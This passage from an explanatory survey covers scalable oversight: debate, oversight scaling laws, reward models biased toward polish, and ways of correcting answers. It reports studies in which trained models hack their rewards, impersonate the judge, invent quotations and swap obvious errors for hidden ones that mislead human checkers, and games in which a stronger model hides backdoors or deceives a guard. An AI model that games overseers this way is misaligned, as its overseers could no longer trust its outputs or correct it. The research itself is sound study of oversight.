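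Suppose a proper check catches a false claim half the time, and the judge carries out each check properly 90% of the time. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 0.55, so it takes six checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. But a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of surviving all six, because the judge could mistakenly reject it at any of them.

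The number of checks an overseer needs depends heavily on what share of the possible checks would reveal the error. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and violates one, a random check finds the violation one time in 20. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes when checking would need 59 random checks to get the risk of missing it below 5%, and it would be quicker to go through all 20 requirements once. Random checking saves effort only when a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks. A long proof with a single bad step resembles the schedule, so a reader who spot-checks it will probably miss the fault.

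The theory gives sufficient conditions, and anyone applying it has to supply values of q and c for their own case. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, with no human participants. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others.

### As the gap in ability grows

The results so far come from particular pairs of judges and models. In 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how the chance of successful oversight changes as the stronger system pulls ahead. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker Guard and a stronger Houdini that tries to get something past it, and rate both on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini leads by d points at the game, the Guard wins with probability

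1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

which is about 9% for a lead of 400 points.

However, a lead in general ability may produce a larger or smaller lead at a particular game. In their model, skill at the game stays flat while a system is too weak to play sensibly, then rises with general ability, and flattens again once the system has mastered the game. If a 400-point lead in general ability produced a lead of only 100 points at the game, the Guard would win 36% of the time.

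Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to contests between many language models in four games. They then used the curves to estimate how well *nested* oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. These are the estimated chances that the whole chain succeeds when the most able system is 400 points above the least able:

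| Game | What the stronger system tries to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of a false claim | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Stay hidden as the traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide malicious functions in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escalate a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

Debate succeeds much more often than the other games, but it still fails almost half the time, and its estimated success rate is even lower for stronger systems. These numbers depend on the chosen models and games, so they are better for comparing the games than for forecasting. They also measure only whether a Guard wins, not what a student would learn from the verdicts.

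### Training a student on the verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. *Reward hacking* means that the student learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 66.7% when it tried the held-out test questions itself.

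The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the student's reward was the share that favoured the solution. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique of the solution, written by the same student model under a different prompt. The student's reward for the critique was the share of verdicts against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the student for correct answers directly.

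| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on correct answers. That gain was only two points, and the more important difference came later in training. With the judge alone, the student's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would matter in real use, because without the correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

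The student trained against the judge alone learned crude tricks. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained this impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Here the weaker overseer's corrections clearly changed the surface form of the answers while their substance got worse. With debate, the student still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks.

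The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle fault. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in bold capitals. Letting the student reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts and the student's accuracy, but made no difference with the normal judge.

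A critic can also recognise an error but fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the right verdict.

More accurate verdicts and a more accurate student do not always go together. Elasky and colleagues got most of debate's benefit from one critique by an untrained critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a student trained with a fixed critic did no better than one trained with the judge alone. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, but the student's solutions kept improving.

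A less accurate judge can sometimes train a student better than a more accurate one. Suppose a harsh critic leaves the judge accepting only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, the judge is right 62.5% of the time. But a correct solution still earns six times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the student towards correct solutions. Now suppose another judge is right 90% of the time at first, but accepts any solution that includes a note saying the judge is already convinced. Once the student discovers this, it has little reason to solve the problem.

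Kenton and colleagues measured only whether the final answer was right, so a student could have reached it by bad reasoning. In mathematics, a critic can point to definite errors, and they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones where correctness is less clear. They also tried replacing the critic with a method that uses fewer resources, in which the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The student learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

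## What a model learns from answers its overseer prefers

In most preference training, the overseer only chooses between two answers, without help from a critic or a debate. What the student learns therefore depends on what the reward model can learn from many such choices.

### From choices to scores

Statisticians call the usual formula linking scores to choices the Bradley-Terry model. Another way to write it is that the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal A's score minus B's score. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B, so zero means an even chance and a positive number favours A. A real reward model computes its scores from the whole text, but suppose that only two features count, whether an answer is correct and whether it is polished:

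log-odds of preferring A = b_c × (difference in correctness) + b_s × (difference in polish)

Each difference is +1 if only A has the feature and −1 if only B has it. The weights b_c and b_s measure how much correctness and polish count.

In this example with invented numbers, an overseer compares pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is right and the other wrong, and one is polished and the other plain. She notices the error in 20% of pairs and picks the right answer. In the rest, she goes by appearance and picks the polished answer 80% of the time. The right answer therefore wins 20% + (80% × 80%) = 84% of the time when it is polished, and 20% + (80% × 20%) = 36% when it is plain.

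The log-odds for 84% and 36% are 1.66 and −0.58. So b_c + b_s = 1.66 and b_c − b_s = −0.58, which means b_c is about 0.54 and b_s is about 1.12. This reward model gives four tidy lines ending in the wrong answer, "x = 2 or x = −1", a higher score than a rambling page ending in the correct answer, "x = 2". That ranking matches the preference of the overseer, who picks the polished wrong answer in 64% of such pairs.

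Training settles on these weights because each choice raises the score of the picked answer and lowers the other's, with a shift equal to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. The overseer picks the wrong answer in 64 out of 100 pairs where that answer is the polished one. Once the reward model predicts 64%, those 64 choices shift the scores by 0.36 each and the other 36 shift them the opposite way by 0.64 each, so they cancel out. More choices from the same overseer would only make the estimate of these weights more precise.

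The weights change if she notices more errors:

| Errors noticed | Right answer wins when polished | Right answer wins when plain | b_c | b_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 36% | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| 37.5% | 87.5% | 50% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 92% | 68% | 1.60 | 0.84 |

Correctness outweighs polish once the overseer notices more than 37.5% of the errors. If she always picked the polished answer when she noticed nothing wrong, the threshold would rise to 50%.

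A student trained against the first of these reward models will probably learn polish first. Polishing an answer raises its score by 1.12 and is possible on every problem, while correcting one raises its score by 0.54 and is possible only on problems the student can solve. But correctness still has a positive weight, so once every answer is polished, the student can raise its score only by being right more often. On this account, a biased overseer slows the student's progress on substance but doesn't stop it.

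That conclusion depends on treating all errors alike. Suppose instead that the 20% she notices are all of one obvious kind, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and that she never notices the rest. Among pairs with a hidden error, she prefers the right answer 80% of the time when it is polished and 20% when it is plain, so b_c is zero. Fixing hidden errors then doesn't raise the student's score. The student can even raise its score by replacing obvious errors with hidden ones, which makes its answers harder to check and no more correct.

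### Pairs that look alike

The reward model can learn to value correctness over polish even if the overseer gets no better at spotting errors. If both answers in a pair are equally polished, she can't use polish to choose between them. Suppose she still notices 20% of errors and guesses otherwise. She then picks the right answer in 60% of pairs, b_c comes out at about 0.41, and nothing pushes b_s in either direction. Her mistakes in the other 40% are random, so they average out over enough pairs, whereas a preference for polish doesn't because it always points the same way.

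Training on these *style-matched pairs* won't remove a reward model's existing preference for polish, perhaps acquired in earlier training, because the answers in each pair don't differ in polish. Matching also works only for the features that somebody thought to match. Length and formatting are fairly easy to match, but answers matched on both can still differ in how confident they sound, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers.

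Ordinary preference data does not match answers for length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, which found that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. Some of this is probably justified, since longer answers may contain more of what the user wanted. But the same work found that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. This may be partly because, if people pick the longer of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time, a reward model that has learned this perfectly will score the longer one higher every time. The student then trains on these scores, which no longer show that people preferred the shorter answer 40% of the time.

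### Testing a reward model with mismatched styles

Researchers usually test a reward model by checking how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Early tests often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. A reward model could also identify the preferred answer by its format. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in the maths questions of RewardBench, a widely used test, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box and the rejected answer puts it after a heading.

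Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to separate substance from surface form. They had GPT-4o write the right and wrong answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used answer keys and program tests to select a right one and a wrong one. For general questions, they prompted the model to insert factual errors, and people checked that the errors were there. In one example, the wrong answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model scored the right version at 4.48 and the wrong one at 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

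GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to give three versions: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three *easy* comparisons, the styles match in the three *normal* ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three *hard* ones.

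The reward model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 89.0% of easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. Guessing would get 50%. The 46.6% is this one model's average over the hard pairs, although the paper's abstract describes it as an average for state-of-the-art models. The mean hard score of the twenty best models in the paper is close to it, at 46.0%, and thirteen of the twenty scored below 50%. On hard maths pairs the top model scored 28.4%, so in most cases a student would have received a higher reward for an elaborate wrong answer than for the correct one.

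A high score on hard pairs does not necessarily mean that a reward model judges content well. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, in the same list, scored 69.4% on hard pairs but only 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it preferred plain answers. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found a similar problem in reward models that score verbosity separately, where the penalty for length could outweigh the credit for a correct answer.

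### Reward models since 2024

Some later reward models do much better. The table gives RM-Bench scores for several of them, along with weights from the two-feature formula. The weights are only a rough guide, because calculating them means treating the share of pairs ranked correctly as the probability of preferring the right answer. However, b_c, calculated from only the easy and hard scores, predicts the normal score to within four points in every row.

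| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | b_c | b_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 (2026) | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 | 0.99 | 1.61 |
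| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted pairs (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on millions of preference pairs that people and AI systems selected together. On one benchmark, the best version prefers the right answer almost regardless of style. Other tests give less favorable results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still treats bias as an unsolved problem in five reward models, three of them from this series. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that top reward models have particular trouble with factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions.

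The data seems to matter more than the underlying language model. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,500 comparisons by qualified human raters. With two standard ways of computing the score, it got 34.8% and 43.6% on hard pairs. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B got 70.1%. The training methods also differed, so data alone doesn't explain the gap. But Qwen3-8B evidently has the ability to distinguish many of these right answers from wrong ones, which training on HelpSteer3 did not bring out.

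Miao and colleagues also show why overall accuracy can mislead. They proposed a new way to compute a reward model's score from the text and tested it on a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini. Overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 59.8%. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% on easy pairs and from 60.2% to 66.0% on normal pairs, but fell from 34.7% to 21.1% on hard pairs. The gain on normal pairs suggests that the model got somewhat better at judging content. It also came to rely much more on style, but overall accuracy does not show this because the changes on easy and hard pairs nearly cancel out.

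Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias without collecting new comparisons. They trained a reward model on ordinary preference data, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair, they measured whether the versions that fitted that pair better also did better on RM-Bench's easy pairs or its hard ones. They used these measurements to calculate weights for the training pairs that would make the reward model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, then retrained it with those weights.

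Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy pairs. On normal pairs, where style gives no help, it went from 70.6% to 69.1%. So the new reward model relied less on style but was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is still useful, because a student would gain less from polishing wrong answers. But the researchers needed pairs with known correct answers to calculate the weights, and they used RM-Bench both for that and to measure the improvement. On RewardBench 2, a more independent test, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

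Other researchers have reward models write out their reasons before choosing. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) train one to list the differences between two answers and label each as material or immaterial. A difference in length is immaterial unless the user asked for a particular length. The model then turns the material differences into criteria and judges the answers by them. It scored 76.1% overall on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the 2024 leader and 96.0% for the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

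Written reasons can also be mere surface form. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a reward model of this kind, rewarding it only for picking the answer that people had preferred. Its accuracy at picking that answer rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the judgements on individual criteria that it gave as reasons became less accurate, falling from 58.6% to 54.3%. When the researchers also guided the choice of criteria and rewarded judgements that a separate model confirmed one criterion at a time, both figures rose, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

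Some evidence suggests that a reward model's bias toward style passes to the student. Liu and colleagues trained students against four reward models. When the reward model did better on hard pairs, the student's scores in a chat test depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench score and its student's performance was 0.55. With so few reward models, chance could produce a correlation like that about 7% of the time.

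### When people judge the trained student

None of these tests shows whether a student trained this way misleads actual people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a student's work before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks where the researchers knew the correct answers.

One task used questions about long stories from QuALITY, each with two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. The other task used programming problems from the APPS collection. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

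The researchers trained the story-answering student in two separate runs with different reward models. One reward model had learned from general preference data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. The other had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about these stories. For programming, there was too little human data to train a reward model, so the student earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program. This imitated the programmers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Only the Chatbot Arena run therefore trained the student with a reward model learned from pairwise choices.

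| Source of the reward | Change in human approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories: verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the student got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there comes from a change in how the wrong answers looked. People also checked the answers at least as carefully as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs the student wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

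Wen and colleagues compared the student's outputs from before and after training. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited evidence that made no sense. Afterwards they were consistent and backed by quotations, some invented. Its programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the first test a human evaluator wrote for it. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried. This resembles the case where a student replaces obvious errors with hidden ones.

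In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded the student for actual correctness instead, and people judged 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, which is nearly the opposite of the main result. People also accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the other runs. On the stories, the student had no incentive to argue well, so readers often said they were unsure even when it was right.

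### The dispute over the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup may account for much of this. They found that the published code cut each story off after a few hundred words before giving it to the student. In about 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the student's argument, but none of the story.

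Under these conditions, the student could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not detect one. The setup made b_c close to zero in the two-feature formula, and only a persuasive argument could raise the score. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the student ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with a newer language model that could read the whole story, gave the story to the reward model too, and let the student reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. They did not rerun the other two setups. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight limit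 on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

Wen and colleagues reply to these points in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The second point is partly convincing, because weaker overseers often can't check the evidence behind an answer. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and mentioned neither restriction. A student that can't see the evidence is also a poor stand-in for one that knows more than its overseer and could give the right answer, but gets more reward for a persuasive wrong one.

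People did accept far more of this student's wrong answers after training than before, but that doesn't establish that normal preference training would have the same effect. The maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues avoids the problem of missing information because its student and judge both had the full question. The student's accuracy still fell while its reward kept rising, but the judge was a language model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human half of the original study, so it is unclear how often people would accept wrong answers from a student that had read the whole story.

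## Corrections that state the fault or rewrite the answer

When an overseer picks one of two answers, the data doesn't record why. If she saw that −1 doesn't solve √(x + 2) = x, she can convey that only by stating the fault or rewriting the answer. The several ways of doing this require different amounts of knowledge and do different kinds of harm when she is mistaken.

| Correction | Example | What the overseer must know | Harm if she is wrong |
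|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passage with an error type | "x = −1" marked as false | Whether that claim is true | The student repeats a falsehood she missed, or drops a truth she marked |
| Mark on each step | Squaring is valid, accepting both roots is not | Whether each step follows from the earlier ones | The student avoids a sound method or keeps a faulty one |
| Option ruled out | "The answer is not −1" | That one option is wrong | Correct answers count as mistakes |
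| Rewrite | A full solution ending in x = 2 | The whole answer | The student copies every error in it |

A weaker overseer can often rule out an option in a problem she couldn't solve, but she can rarely write a better solution than the student's.

### Marking the faulty passage

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares feedback that marks specific errors with ordinary preferences. The student was T5-large, a small model that answered factual questions using passages containing the relevant information. The same workers gave both kinds of feedback, and each kind took about six minutes per question. For the first, they marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked sentences that were false or unsupported by the passages, and noted missing information. For the second, they compared four answers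 in pairs and picked the better of each pair based on all the errors they could find, without recording them.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of fault and added up the weighted scores. The factual reward model gives each sentence +1 or −1. If one of four sentences is false, the factual part of the reward, with their weight of 0.5, is 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, compared with 2 for four true sentences. The deduction is also applied to the false sentence itself. A preference reward model gives one score for the whole text, so the student needs many examples to learn what lowered it.

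| Training | Phrases without irrelevance or repetition | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| One overall preference | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

The three reward models produced these figures, so the comparison favours the student trained to score well on them. But people who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions found a similar pattern. When they compared whole answers, they preferred the student trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

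The middle row counts against the claim that preferences teach only style. The student made fewer factual errors but wrote slightly more irrelevant or repetitive text. Learning only style should have made its writing tidier but no more accurate. The preference reward model matched the workers' preferences on just 57.2% of pairs, yet that was enough to make the student more accurate. This fits the earlier point that an overseer's random mistakes average out over many comparisons.

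However, these workers were not weaker overseers, because they had the source passages and the student was a small model whose errors they could find. The result shows that preferences can reflect the substance of answers when the people choosing can judge it.

Training with a separate reward for each type of fault covers only the types that have a reward. When Wu and colleagues removed the factual reward, the student answered more directly but made things up, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell to 64.0%, below its starting point of 73.5% on the same questions. When they removed the relevance reward instead, the student copied so much from the passages that its answers grew by about three-quarters.

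Marking errors can also reintroduce a preference for style. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the assertive answers contained more. A factual reward model trained on those marks would score confident writing as more accurate. Asking about facts separately keeps the overseer's taste for polish out of the factual score only if polish doesn't also make her miss errors.

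### Marking each step

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A student can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and rewarding the answer would reinforce that reasoning too. The overseer can mark the steps without knowing the final answer, but she needs to judge every inference. If she believes that squaring an equation is never allowed, she will mark a valid step as wrong and push the student away from a useful method.

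Having experts mark every step of a solution is expensive, so Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, tried to train a process reward model on unreliable automatic marks. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 solutions to biology questions, such as whether reducing the activity of one gene in a certain type of cell affects another gene. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged each step under three different prompts. Other marks came from having models continue the solution from each step several times and checking how often they reached the right answer. A majority vote decided each step's final mark.

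Having a model continue from a step and checking its final answer is a rough test of whether the step is right. A solution could claim that squaring never adds false roots, and this false step would pass if the continuation substituted −1 anyway and rejected it. A valid step could also fail if the rest of the problem was too hard for the model.

Chan and colleagues therefore looked for marks that were more likely to be reliable. They checked whether the labellers agreed about a step and whether they also tended to agree about the 20 steps most similar to it. They tested the resulting reward models by having them choose the best of eight solutions to questions about a type of cell that they had left out of training. Scores are F1, which penalises both false positives and missed ones:

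| How the final answer was chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One solution | 53.2 |
| Majority vote among solutions | 55.6 |
| Reward model trained on all marks | 64.0 |
| Reward model trained on 100,000 selected solutions | About 64.5 |

Using only the marks that passed both agreement checks, about 62% of the total, kept the score near 64. But when a different model wrote the solutions, the reward model trained on everything scored 70.6, while two versions trained on selected solutions scored 69.7 and 68.4. Filtering seems to greatly reduce the number of marks needed without reliably improving the score.

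The labellers were noisy, but they weren't weaker overseers, because they all had access to the correct final answer and the model that judged the steps was eight times the size of the student. They all came from the Qwen3 family, so they may share errors that checking for agreement can't remove. These scores measure only whether the chosen solution's final answer was right. Chan and colleagues' main argument for marking steps is that a correct answer can rest on an invented biological pathway, and the scores don't measure how often that happened in the chosen solutions.

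### Ruling out an answer

A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) calls a judgement like this, which identifies a wrong option, a *complementary label*. The paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such labels even if nobody knows the right answers.

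Each question has K options, each with its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether her option is correct. They get an ordinary label if she says yes and a complementary label if she says no.

Suppose there are 400 questions with four options each. The randomly chosen specialist is the one for the right option about a quarter of the time, so about 100 specialists say yes and 300 say no. On the 300 questions where the specialist said no, the AI system chose the excluded option 30 times. It was certainly wrong on those and probably wrong on others too. Each question has three wrong options, and the specialist excluded one of them at random, so she will catch only about a third of the system's wrong answers. That implies about 90 wrong answers and 210 right ones, or 70% accuracy.

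The general formula is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

where A is the estimated accuracy and q is the share of these questions on which the system avoided the excluded option. Here q is 270/300 = 0.9, so A = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The estimate is less precise than one based on known answers. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is 5.2 percentage points here, compared with 2.6 points for 300 ordinary labels. To match the precision of ordinary labels, the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary ones, which is about 3.9 times in this example and would be about 12.4 times with ten options. They can also combine the 300 exclusions with the 100 answers that specialists confirmed, which lowers the standard error to about 3.4 points.

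The specialist must be chosen at random because experts who could exclude any option they liked might pick the most obviously wrong one. A system that never chose those options would then get an estimated accuracy of 100%, however often it chose less obvious wrong options. Each time a specialist mistakenly excludes a correct option that the system chose, the estimate in this example falls by a full point, because the formula counts one caught error as three.

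An important advantage of this method over asking someone to judge an answer is that the specialist doesn't need to read the AI system's reasoning. She considers only the question and one option, so fluent arguments and good formatting can't influence her. But the method doesn't work for open-ended proofs or essays, because it needs a fixed list of options and someone who can judge each one.

A student also learns little when one option is ruled out, since three remain. Yin and colleagues instead used the accuracy estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI system designs, and report that this improved the system's performance. The search used the labels to compare how well the designs worked overall, without giving any design the correct answers.

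### Written critiques

An overseer who can see what is wrong but can't fix it may write a critique and leave the repair to the student. For example, an overseer can usefully write "Check both candidate solutions in the original equation" without knowing which one fails. But a false objection can lead the student to damage a correct answer.

Researchers who train a model to write critiques must decide which critiques to reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model revises a program after reading a critique, and the researchers run the revised program to see whether it works. A comment about formatting is rewarded only if it leads to working code. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks, including dialogue and summarisation, and rewards critiques by comparing the revised answer with the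 original. This avoids having to judge the critique itself, but the reward then depends on how the comparison treats style. If tidier answers tend to win, "number your steps" could receive as much reward as "check −1".

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training a model to write critiques of flawed answers instead of copying correct ones. On most tests, a mathematics model trained on 50,000 such examples matched or beat models trained on more than two million. The tests measure mathematical performance, so the critiques probably taught substance as well as style. But GPT-4o, a capable model, wrote the critiques used for training, so it remains unclear whether a weaker overseer could write good enough ones.

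### Having the stronger model rewrite the answers

If a weaker overseer writes a full answer and developers train the student to copy it, the student may lose accuracy it already had. To avoid this, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues proposed *refinement* in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025, first circulated in 2024). The student rewrites the weak answers, then trains on its own versions.

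Their simplest example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. They asked a small model, Falcon-7B, who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in a pirate voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on answers like this, it picked up the voice but became less useful. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it said it would instruct the user to come up with some, and gave none. For refinement, they took GPT-3.5 Turbo before the pirate training, showed it several pirate answers as examples, and asked it the film question. It named Paul Newman in a pirate voice, and they used answers like that for training.

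In this experiment, GPT-4o rates content and style separately, each from 1 to 10. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the student on 100 questions each from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, which covers general requests. The numbers are averages over four weak overseers.

| Training data | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
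|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined answers | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak answers, passed on through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Passing weak answers through an intermediate model taught the student the style but badly damaged the content. Mixing in the student's own answers mostly preserved the content but taught little of the style. Refinement did reasonably well on both. The content score also covers helpfulness and detail, so it doesn't measure correctness alone. Still, a single overall score would have hidden most of these differences.

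Refinement works in this case because the weak answers show what kind of answer the overseer wants, and the student supplies the facts. Somerstep and colleagues model the student as inferring a hidden *concept*, such as "talk like a pirate", from these examples.

For instance, suppose a model initially gives a 1% chance that the user wants a pirate voice, and each example is five times as likely if the user does want one. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 125 to 99 (about 56%) after three examples, and reach 3,125 to 99 (about 97%) after five. John Wayne's name doesn't prevent this, because the answer is still much more likely to come from someone who wants a pirate voice. In their analysis, the chance of inferring the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, although worse examples slow this down.

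That argument fails if the overseer's errors look like part of what she wants. In another experiment, the researchers wanted a model to write about women more often in stories about male-dominated jobs. The training data consisted of short biographies of real women with factual errors added. When they asked the student to infer the pattern behind these biographies, it picked up harmful ideas about women from the false accounts of their achievements. They got better results by asking it simply to improve each biography:

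| Student and training | Accuracy (0 to 10) | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, unchanged | 8.76 | 92% |
| Trained on faulty biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| Trained on improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

Some of the repairs were incomplete. Judith Love Cohen was an aerospace engineer who worked on a guidance system that helped bring the Apollo 13 crew home. The faulty biography called her a marine biologist who had helped rescue a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The student's improved version corrected her profession to aerospace engineer but kept the Arctic rescue. A reader who knew only her profession would have had less reason to doubt this version than the original, because the obvious error was gone.

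### The limits of refinement

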